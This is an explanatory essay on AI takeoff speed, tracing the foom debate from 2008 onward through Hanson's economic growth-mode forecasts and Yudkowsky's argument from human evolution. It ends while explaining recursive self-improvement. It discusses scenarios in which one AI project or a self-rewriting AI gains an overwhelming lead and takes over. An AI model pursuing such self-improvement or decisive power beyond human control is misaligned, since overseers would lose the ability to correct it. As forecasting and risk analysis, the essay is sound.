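# Human evolution and economic history as evidence about AI takeoff: the argument from the 2008 foom debate to 2026

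## The question and the two historical comparisons

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the long-run risks of AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about what that period will look like. Some expect a single project to cross a threshold and, within hours or months, have a system nobody else can match. Others expect AI to speed up research and production across the whole economy, with many firms and governments taking part and none getting far ahead. Because there is no past takeoff to study, the first camp has argued from the rise of humans among the apes and the second from the record of economic growth.

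The idea behind the sudden version is older than the debate. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in Gizmodo). This loop of machines designing better machines could in principle run through a whole industry, with each generation of AI helping thousands of engineers build the next. The debaters used "foom" for the extreme case, in which one system or project takes off within hours to months because the system improves itself.

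The answer affects what anyone worried about AI should do now. The blogger Scott Alexander, who had followed the argument since 2008, explained why in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If AI's abilities rise gradually, people will notice that something enormous is under way before the danger is at its worst. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. The result then depends on ordinary competition between companies and states, which offers many chances to influence events but no single point of control. If abilities jump suddenly, there is no such warning. Conventional opinion may still put powerful AI thirty years off on the day it happens, and researchers must already have worked out, without trial and error on the actual system, how to make it pursue the aims its designers intend. Whoever built the system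 controls the process. Alexander concluded that the slower a takeoff one expects, the less one should try to perfect every technical detail in advance, and the more one should build the capacity to steer governments and companies.

### The people and the exchanges

Most of the argument comes from four people. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who spent nine years as a computer researcher, reasons mainly from studies of economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, is the chief advocate of foom. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over arguing the gradualist side in 2018. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group with a large project on sudden jumps in past technologies. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace said the project aimed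 to find out when such jumps happened, how often, and what kinds of situation caused them.

The main exchanges were these:

- 2008: Hanson published a forecast from the history of growth in June, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In November and December Hanson and Yudkowsky argued post by post on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- 2011: the two debated in person in June at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.
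- 2013: MIRI published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It includes a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in which Yudkowsky restated the case for an intelligence explosion, starting from Good's paragraph.
- 2017: Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in a pair of posts about what AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, implied for the old debate.
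- 2018: on 23 February Grace's group published AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AGI being artificial general intelligence. A day later Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the case for a gradual takeoff.
- 2021 to 2022: Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in chatrooms between September and November 2021, and MIRI published the logs.

Everyone in this group thinks AI is important, and they disagree less than their rhetoric can suggest. In a November 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson listed the views they shared. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that long-term historical trends were some evidence about the future, though not strong evidence. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded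 AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Though both probabilities are fairly small, a tenfold gap matters when the event is one project overpowering everyone else. Hanson thought machine intelligence would more probably arrive first through emulations, which are computer copies of real human brains. Christiano doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either, and Alexander reports that he gives it about one chance in three.

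### The comparisons in their simplest form

The hominid analogy starts from the short evolutionary distance between humans and chimpanzees. Humans build nuclear power stations and have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing remotely similar. In the September 2021 log of his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human effect on the environment. If artificial minds are like this, a small improvement to a modestly useful system could produce one that takes on almost any task.

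Alexander argues from neuron counts, which roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. Only the second step produced a species that took over the world. OpenAI increased the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) about a hundredfold between its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By analogy, most increases of that kind might bring incremental improvement until one changed everything, and nobody could identify that one beforehand from its size.

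The growth-mode analogy looks at the economy as a whole. Hanson sees long periods of roughly steady growth separated by rare, abrupt switches. People foraged, then farmed, then industrialised, and each time output began to double much faster than before. Advanced AI would be the next switch. Hanson's figures imply an economy that doubles within weeks, but the gains would be spread across a great many firms and their suppliers. Hanson granted that some innovations had left a single winner. For example, the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results among competitors, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between them. Alexander illustrates the analogy with the progression from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway. Each invention gave other people something to build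 on, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment.

Christiano and Grace altered this second comparison, and neither version depends on Hanson's particular series of growth modes. Christiano argues that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world. He therefore expects annual world economic growth, now about 3 percent, to pass through something like 30 percent before reaching much higher rates. Grace's group asks how often past technologies jumped far above their own trends, and treats AI like any other technology unless someone gives a good reason to treat it differently.

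### Speed, continuity and concentration

"Fast takeoff" has had at least three meanings, and much of the argument has gone wrong because people switched between them. The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is an attempt to separate two of these meanings, discontinuous progress and fast but continuous progress.

Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

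AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past trends would predict, and gives its size as the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once. Chess programs made such a jump in 2007, worth a little over five years. The definition applies to one measure at a time, and progress that is smooth on one measure can be abrupt on another. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. The rate of improvement never changes, but the year the AI goes from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Similarly, AI Impacts notes that Good's intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, although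 people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference.

Concentration is about who holds power at the end. It depends on how easily rivals can copy the leader, whether the leader needs their products, and whether quality comes from a few crucial design choices, which one team might get right alone, or from thousands of small ones.

The three need not occur together. Hanson forecasts a takeoff that is very fast but not at all concentrated. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares continuous but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

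They also affect one another, which is partly why people confuse them. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the ability of the best systems doubles every two years, the leader's systems are about 9 percent more capable than the rival's. If it doubles every week, three months allows thirteen doublings, and the leader's systems are about 8,000 times as capable. One project can therefore gain an overwhelming advantage even when progress is perfectly smooth, if progress is fast enough and rivals cannot copy the work in the meantime.

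Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. He uses it for a takeoff in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. It may also begin sooner than a fast one, because weaker AI would have a large effect early on. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

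### Inside view, outside view and reference class

The argument about AI rests on a more general disagreement about how to forecast. Suppose a city wants to estimate the cost of a new subway. Its planners can price the tunnels, stations and trains in the design and add them up. Forecasters call this the inside view, because it uses only the details of the case at hand. The planners can instead look at how far other cities' rail projects ran over budget and estimate where their own is likely to fall among them. This is the outside view, and the earlier projects are the reference class.

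The difference can be large. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), British planners who estimate that a railway will cost £4 billion should add £1.6 billion if they can accept an even chance of overrunning, and £2.7 billion if they can accept only a one-in-ten chance. Planners seldom make such adjustments. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg found that none of several hundred transport forecasts used a reference class, though the outside view is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both methods with equal skill. But as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges, the outside view may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than any past case.

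In November 2008 Yudkowsky sorted forecasting problems by what one knows about their causes. If each part behaves predictably, as with a moon rocket, one can calculate an outcome that nobody has ever seen. If the problem comes "from a barrel of causally similar problems", as building projects do, the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, works best. He thinks AI belongs to a third group, in which the underlying causes themselves change. He argued that people who try the outside view on these problems only end up quarrelling about which past cases are similar. In his view, the best anyone can do is picture the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, which he called the weak inside view. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so he argued against projecting it unchanged into a world where the engineers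 are machines that think a million times faster.

He later named the quarrel "reference class tennis", in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One commenter had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero, while Hanson classed it with changes of growth mode and got a very different forecast. In Alexander's parody, one player calls AI slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other calls it fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. Hanson objected, in a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, that he had offered far more than one projection from past jumps. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are.

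That is a fair reply, but it does not say which categories to use. The choice matters, as the rise of humans shows, because that event belongs to both comparisons. Yudkowsky treats it as a biological jump, in which a small change to the brain had vast effects, and sees farming and industry as things the same brains did afterwards. Hanson treats it as a change of growth mode, in a list that runs from animal brains through humans and farming to industry. The biological reading suggests that the next jump will come from a change inside a single kind of mind, while Hanson's list places the rise of humans beside two later and much better documented cases in which the gains spread widely. Yudkowsky objected that farming "sets too low a standard" for such a list, and that grouping all these events under the word "singularity" almost settles the argument by the choice of word. Hanson answered that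 his categories were not arbitrary, because they came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades.

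## Hanson's growth modes and the forecast he drew from them

Hanson's growth figures come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he began in 1998, ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky. In it he fitted one formula to two million years of economic history. He revised the paper in 2000, and later writers usually cite it by that year. Historians had long divided the past into eras of slower and faster growth, and economists had modelled single transitions such as the Industrial Revolution. As far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted a quantitative model to the whole sequence.

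### The data and the model

Economists have direct estimates of world output for only the last century or two. For earlier periods Hanson relied on the economic historian Bradford DeLong (1998), who estimated output from population. Through most of history people lived close to subsistence, so output rose roughly in step with population. Hanson kept most of DeLong's series but replaced the population figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which came from a single forty-year-old source. The newer estimates he used were about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points.

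Hanson's simplest model is a sum of exponentials. Each term stands for one way of making a living and doubles at its own fixed interval. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years and contains a new sector of size 1 that doubles every 15 years. The new sector is about 3 percent of the whole after 75 years, about half after 150 years, and about 97 percent after 225 years. The economy as a whole then grows about sixty times as fast as before, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. Most fast-growing industries never come to dominate the economy, because they slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. Hanson's modes are the rare exceptions that kept their growth rate until they made up most of the economy.

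Hanson suggested that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This reading of the formula is more plausible than the literal one, which implies that industry already existed on a tiny scale among our ape-like ancestors.

A sum of four terms fits the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The doubling times are 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The 58-year term matches no obvious era, and it seems to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode x with a new mode y:

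C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution form. When a is 1, it is the ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, which suits a new mode that competes with the old one, as farming competed with hunting for land and labour. The switch is gradual when a is close to zero, which suits modes that help each other, as better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for the arrival of industry. This fit uses three terms instead of four and has an average error of 1.7 percent.

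| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | none given |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row is the one the economy approaches in Hanson's fitted model. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which the model explains as a point partway through the transition from farming to industry. Growth in any year is a weighted average of the farming rate and the industrial rate. Because a is so low, the weight on industry takes more than four centuries to climb from 10 to 90 percent, and it passes one-half in 2020.

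### Working the forecast

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by the earlier factors of 246, 152 and 144 gives new doubling times of about 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson used less rounded numbers and got 2.1 weeks for the second. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

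Starting from the observed doubling time of 15 years gives a different answer. Farming's doubling time of 900 years is only 60 times as long, so the historical speed-ups run from about 60 to about 250 times. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives three weeks to three months. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson quoted the 15-year doubling and the 60- to 250-fold range but concluded that output would soon double in "a week to a month". That is closer to the 1.3 to 5.5 weeks obtained by dividing 6.3 years by the same factors. Hanson had kept the two calculations separate in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where the 15-year doubling is about 60 times as fast as farming's and the eventual six-year doubling is about 150 times as fast.

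The choice of formula matters even more. With a plain sum of four exponentials, the past speed-ups include the two small steps into and out of the puzzling 58-year mode, and the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson first announced the idea on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), and gave a range of one month to four years. The precision of his later forecast comes mostly from a way of combining terms that fits only slightly better, with a total squared error 8.5 percent smaller. Even the slowest of these doubling times, four years, means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the world economy's current rate.

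Hanson had less evidence for the date of the next transition. By his count, output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. Industry had already passed nine doublings, so by this measure the next transition was overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the transition comes around 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 based on brain growth.

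Hanson also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It gave nearly the same industrial doubling time as before, 6.4 years, and he concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his transition dates.

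If the change to a new growth mode were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, as measured by Hanson's formula, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, output might grow a million-fold.

In a June 2008 post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson called his estimate unconditional, meaning that he had not derived it from any particular invention, including AI. He then asked what could speed up a whole economy that much, and arrived at machine intelligence. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small share of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to total output. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and machines that replaced human workers would remove the shortage of labor, the one shortage that affects every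 industry.

In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Factories can make machine workers far faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so labour would get cheaper at the same pace. And as more people use and study computers, computers improve faster. His case requires only that machines do most mental work about as well as people, not that any one machine redesign itself, as Good's intelligence explosion does.

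### The four transitions and who gained from them

Hanson's growth forecast leaves open who would gain from a new growth mode, which he discussed separately in two blog posts in June 2008. *Outside View of Singularity* lists perhaps four past transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Yudkowsky objected to grouping these together. Hanson argued that the pioneers of each new mode had gained less of an advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the one before.

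Hanson set out the evidence a day earlier, in *History of Transition Inequality*. Among the first many-celled organisms, a probably tiny lineage came to dominate life on Earth. Everyone now alive seems to descend from a few thousand people at most, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced the earlier ones. By contrast, invading farmers in Europe, Africa and Bali seem to have supplied only 20 to 50 percent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm before the newcomers could replace them.

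For industry he compared numbers of descendants. Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of those alive today descend from them, and put their gain at less than 2.5-fold. (Half divided by 18 percent is nearer 2.8, but the conclusion survives.)

He offered three explanations:

- Fewer generations now pass in each doubling of the economy, so pioneers have less time to multiply before others catch up.
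- Ideas spread more easily. When lineages cannot share information, a new ability spreads only as its holders displace everyone else. Once others can copy it, they survive.
- Competitors depend on one another more. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to outsiders.

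Hanson admitted that the first explanation is sensitive to generation times, and AI would change them drastically, since copying a program takes seconds. He considered the other two trends fairly robust and concluded from them that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

This part of his case is weaker than the growth forecast. Counting descendants leaves out much of what people fear from AI. Hanson himself noted that Western Europe gained more in output than in population, and a commenter replied that what matters is inequality of power. Nineteenth-century Europeans, for example, ruled much of the world without replacing its inhabitants.

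Another commenter, on *Outside View of Singularity*, pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether information will leak as easily as before, and the historical trend cannot settle that question.

The argument also depends on how fast rivals copy. Hanson allowed that a pioneer's head start might last for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. For this to hold when output doubles every two weeks, rivals would have to catch up within days or weeks, whereas industrial imitators had decades. Machine workers might be able to copy that quickly, but if they could not, a modest lead would become enormous at Hanson's growth rates.

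### Few cases and uncertain figures

The most obvious objection to the forecast is that it rests on so few cases. Four transitions yield only three speed-ups, because nothing comparable precedes the growth of brains. One of the three compares the size of the largest animal's brain with the output of an economy, and Hanson conceded that these are not directly comparable. That leaves two speed-ups within economic history, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two numbers can be close by chance, and they are weak evidence of how much a third might differ.

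The figures are also uncertain. The hunting era's doubling time rests on very few population estimates. Hanson's source for them found that the genetic evidence could not rule out steady exponential growth, but that does not show that growth was steady. Estimates for historical times are poor too. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant agreed that the population data for AD 1 to 1500 seem "super noisy".

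Estimates of recent output also depend on judgement. About three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and DeLong allowed for this, "somewhat arbitrarily", by multiplying growth in output per person since then by four. That adjustment accounts for two of the nine or so doublings that Hanson credits to industry. DeLong also published a series without it, but Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, which includes it.

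The 6.3-year doubling is the least secure number in the forecast, because world output has never doubled that fast. The fitted curve implies that output should have doubled in about thirteen years from 2000. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that it took until 2019. The two series measure output somewhat differently, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is evidence against a shift towards six-year doublings and supports the longer range of three weeks to three months over Hanson's one to two weeks.

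### One accelerating curve

Another objection is that the data, even if accurate, don't show separate modes, because growth may have been accelerating all along. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, and says that either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain this.

In exponential growth, output y grows at a constant rate s. In the accelerating version the rate depends on the size of the economy:

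growth rate of y = s × y^B, with B greater than zero

The reasoning is that a larger economy supports more people who can have ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated B at 0.55 from output figures going back to 10,000 BC. With that value, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next takes 13 years and the one after that about 9. Infinitely many doublings fit into the roughly 41 years after 2019, so output follows what mathematicians call a hyperbolic curve and becomes infinite on a definite date.

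The prediction is absurd if taken literally, and has been notorious since 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. He takes this as a sign of where the system may be heading, which could be an enormous increase in output, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He also argues that people who expect steady growth are the ones who need to explain why, since the standard theory produces it only when economists assume it.

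Hanson had tested a hyperbola in his own paper. It fitted much worse, with an average error of 10 percent, and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours his modes less than it seems to, because his models have eight adjustable parameters while a hyperbola has two or three, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. A participant in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, had dealt systematically with how to measure fit.

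Roodman responded by building chance into the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that follows. Most of the actual figures then fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. On a graph with suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small fluctuations around a straight line.

However, Roodman's model fits poorly with the surge of growth in the nineteenth century and with the stable growth of recent decades, according to the abstract of an earlier version of his paper. Hanson's modes would produce this pattern, a sudden rise in the growth rate followed by a plateau. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. But Roodman argues in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that history contains other slowdowns,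 and that each ended in a burst of innovation. Nobody can tell from the growth curve alone whether the current slowdown will end the same way.

The two readings differ mainly in how much warning of a takeoff they imply. If growth follows a hyperbola, it climbs through every intermediate rate, and people would see the economy speed up well before it became unrecognisable. If growth comes in separate modes, it can stay ordinary for decades until a new sector, long too small to notice, takes over within a few years. Roodman points out that a cascade of ever faster modes would, like a hyperbola, reach infinity in finite time. For example, nine doublings at two weeks each take 18 weeks, and nine more at 150 times that speed take less than a day. Hanson expected physical limits to stop the process before output became infinite.

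Hanson was more cautious about the whole pattern than readers might infer from his figures. The printed magazine article opens with him saying he expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come and might be "just as dramatic".

In November 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, in an exchange the two later reprinted.

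## Yudkowsky's argument from the rise of humans in 2008

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating the wrong quantity. Output and population measure how much of something exists, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how well-designed things come to exist and what speeds up the search for better designs. In June 2008, he sketched a history of the world in those terms in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He added detail between 19 November and 2 December in a series of posts that he and Hanson later reprinted. The rise of humans is the latest large step in this history, and self-improving AI would be the next.

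### Search and its three quantities

Yudkowsky uses "optimization process" to mean anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If you take a car apart and put the pieces together at random, you will almost never get something that moves, let alone a car, so whatever produces cars can't be arranging parts at random. Natural selection is an optimization process because it finds organisms that are good at reproducing, and human thought is one because it finds designs that serve people's own, more varied purposes.

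In *Life's Story Continues* he breaks the speed of such a process down into three quantities:

- Optimization resources are what the search has to work with, such as the number of animals in a population or the computing power available to a program.
- Optimization efficiency is how much searching the process gets out of those resources, which depends on how the searcher itself works.
- The search neighbourhood, which he also calls the optimization slope, is the supply of better designs within reach of the current one. It covers both how many there are and how much better they are.

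If a mutation lets a species get more food from the same land, its population grows and more mutations appear in each generation, which gives evolution more resources for its search. Yudkowsky guessed that the speed of evolution would then rise only with the logarithm of the population, so that going from 1,000 animals to 10,000 helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. He admitted that he was judging by eye and hadn't done the mathematics. The search doesn't become more efficient, because it still works by the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Sexual reproduction did change that cycle, by adding the recombination of genes from two parents. Yudkowsky calls a change to the search process "meta-level" and a change to what it finds "object-level". A cat, for example, is an object-level product, even though it is far more complicated than the process that made it.

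Hanson took this to be a theory in which meta-level changes drive history, and Yudkowsky replied that it was not that simple. He thought meta-level changes were rare, so most of history consists of one object-level innovation making others possible. The first animals with specialised cells, for example, opened up a vast range of new bodies without much changing how selection worked. Yudkowsky also called it a matter of taste whether the first cells count as meta-level, and when he got to DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. Categories this loose can help organise a history, but they are hard to use for measurement.

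### From chance to human brains

Yudkowsky argued that the universe had no cumulative search for about nine billion years. A star that burned longer than its neighbours passed nothing on to later stars. Everything formed by accident, and accidents rarely produce anything intricate. A pattern that needs forty yes-or-no choices to come out right will appear by chance about once in a trillion tries.

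The first replicator ended this period. Yudkowsky supposed that it had one chance in 10^30 of forming and that it then made ten billion copies of itself. Someone inspecting objects at random would then be ten billion times as likely to find a replicator, though the chance would still be only one in 10^20. He thought the copying errors mattered much more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became common, and their own errors led to designs still further from the original.

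Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to separate search from quantity. Someone removes several tons of primitive replicators from the early Earth and puts back a few dozen modern cells. A graph of population or total mass would show a collapse, even though evolution would have advanced by billions of years. The lost mass would return after a few doublings.

Brains came much later, and for hundreds of millions of years they had little lasting effect on what got designed. A cat learns all its life, but what it learned disappears when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but natural selection produced both designs, and neither animal could design what the other builds. Humans were the first animals whose brains could design almost anything and whose discoveries accumulated, through language and then writing. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new adaptation,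 while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

To show how hard the rise of humans would have been to foresee, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but have never seen an intelligence. One suspects that hominids with language will one day design complex machines within centuries. The other replies that animals have had brains for ages without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe hardly compares with a dividing cell. The sceptic adds that even if hominids learn to build on one another's ideas, chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genome and so ought to be 95 percent as good at it. The sceptic is wrong even though these objections are sensible, which makes the dialogue a good warning against dismissing a forecast because nothing like it has happened before. However, one could write the same dialogue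 about a forecast that later failed, so it is not evidence that another such jump is coming.

### The step from apes to humans

The hominid argument has three premises. The first is that natural selection did not become much more powerful. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky denies that it sped up during hominid evolution, and elsewhere he treats its resources and efficiency as roughly constant. A week later he hedged this, writing that selection on brain genes in particular may have strengthened over the last few million years, because of sexual selection or because brains came to account for more of the differences in fitness. In *New report* (2013), he moved further from the premise, reading the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain size had brought increasing gains in fitness.

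Yudkowsky then argued that the biological changes were modest. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, and their brains still have very similar overall anatomy. Human brains are about three times the usual size for a primate of our build, and he saw no sign that they take a thousand times as many genes to make.

The last premise, which nobody in the debate disputes, is that the effect was enormous. Yudkowsky pointed out that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order, but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. A chimpanzee also cannot use science, however carefully someone describes the experimental method to it.

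Yudkowsky's firmest conclusion was that hominid evolution did not show steeply diminishing returns. Critics often suggested that each further gain in intelligence might take exponentially more effort than the last. He answered that hominid evolution should then have slowed dramatically, but it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection had worked blindly, by trying small variations on what already existed, so he expected a designer that understood what it was doing to have an easier time.

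Yudkowsky was much less sure that general intelligence has a threshold, a point at which adding one last component makes a mind far more powerful. On 2 December he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" one, as does the sudden improvement in tools and art that he associated with the Cro-Magnons, a few tens of thousands of years ago. But a few million years is long enough for many complex adaptations to evolve, and the gap may be their combined effect. Evolution also could not have added the last part to a mind that didn't work without it, since every ancestor had to be a working animal. He also considered that the decisive change might have been in motivation, with more curious individuals putting the same brainpower to new uses. In that case, an AI would show no jump at the corresponding point and would be useful at earlier stages than the comparison with apes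 suggests. He allowed that the comparison might not apply at all to programs that people write.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky described how a steady search might produce such a sudden result. Apes that modelled one another's minds may have become better at modelling their own, which made language possible. Language may then have led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit others, and wit became attractive to mates. He summarised the process as "We fell up the stairs". In terms of his three quantities, neither the resources nor the efficiency of selection had to change, because the hominids had reached an unusually rich search neighbourhood. He called the sequence an unoriginal guess and the human case a sample of one, and he thought it very hard to predict what will cascade.

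This story fits badly with constant selection. When animals choose mates for their wit, their brains affect which brains evolve next. A commenter on *Life's Story Continues* argued that the products of evolution had therefore been influencing evolution for a long time. If so, the human jump is weaker evidence about what blind selection of constant strength can achieve, and somewhat better evidence that feedback can make intelligence rise quickly, though each round of this feedback took a generation.

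### Why farming and industry rank lower

Yudkowsky ranked farming and industry below the arrival of humans, despite their similar effect on growth, because neither changed the brain structures that people use to search for solutions. The first farmers had the same brain structures as people today.

Farming mainly increased the resources available to the search. It supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, though Yudkowsky doubted that they did a hundred times as much useful thinking, and poor nutrition may have made each of them think slightly worse. He was more impressed by what farming led to. Settled farmers traded repeatedly and kept records of their debts, which led to writing. Their surpluses also fed specialists. He suspected that going from one hunter-gatherer to a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about a subject was a smaller advance than going from those farmers to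 one person who thinks about it for a lifetime.

Writing and science changed how people think, and Yudkowsky credited them with much of the later acceleration, but he thought their effect on the brain was shallow. No known training can turn an arbitrary person into Einstein, and he concluded from this that a few small genetic differences matter more than a hundred years of self-help books.

Yudkowsky also distrusted growth figures as a measure of better design. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy and hunts 20 percent better. It can replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, the land will support fewer wolves. Better weapons may likewise leave a human population the same size or smaller.

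Yudkowsky allowed for some extrapolation. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could well believe that the economy would come to double about every seven years, because the brain would be almost the same as before. He objected to making the same forecast for an AI that rewrites itself. The only event he accepted as comparable in size to such an AI was the dawn of life, and he did not think anyone could extrapolate from that either.

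### When the search improves the searcher

Genes do not redesign natural selection, apart from rare exceptions such as sex, and human inventions have not redesigned the human brain. But Yudkowsky expected that a sufficiently advanced AI could redesign its own algorithms. A programmer writing a chess program uses knowledge of chess, general methods of solving problems, and brain circuits that evolution built. An advanced AI could write one using its own knowledge and algorithms. If it instead designed a better way of storing and retrieving memories than the one it used, it could install the new method in itself and start its next task as a slightly better designer.

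He explained the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, you will have received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If you buy more bonds with it, those bonds pay interest too. Writing y for the total return, t for time and m for the rate of interest, the two cases are:

interest spent: y = m × t

interest reinvested: dy/dt = m × y, which gives y = e^(m × t)

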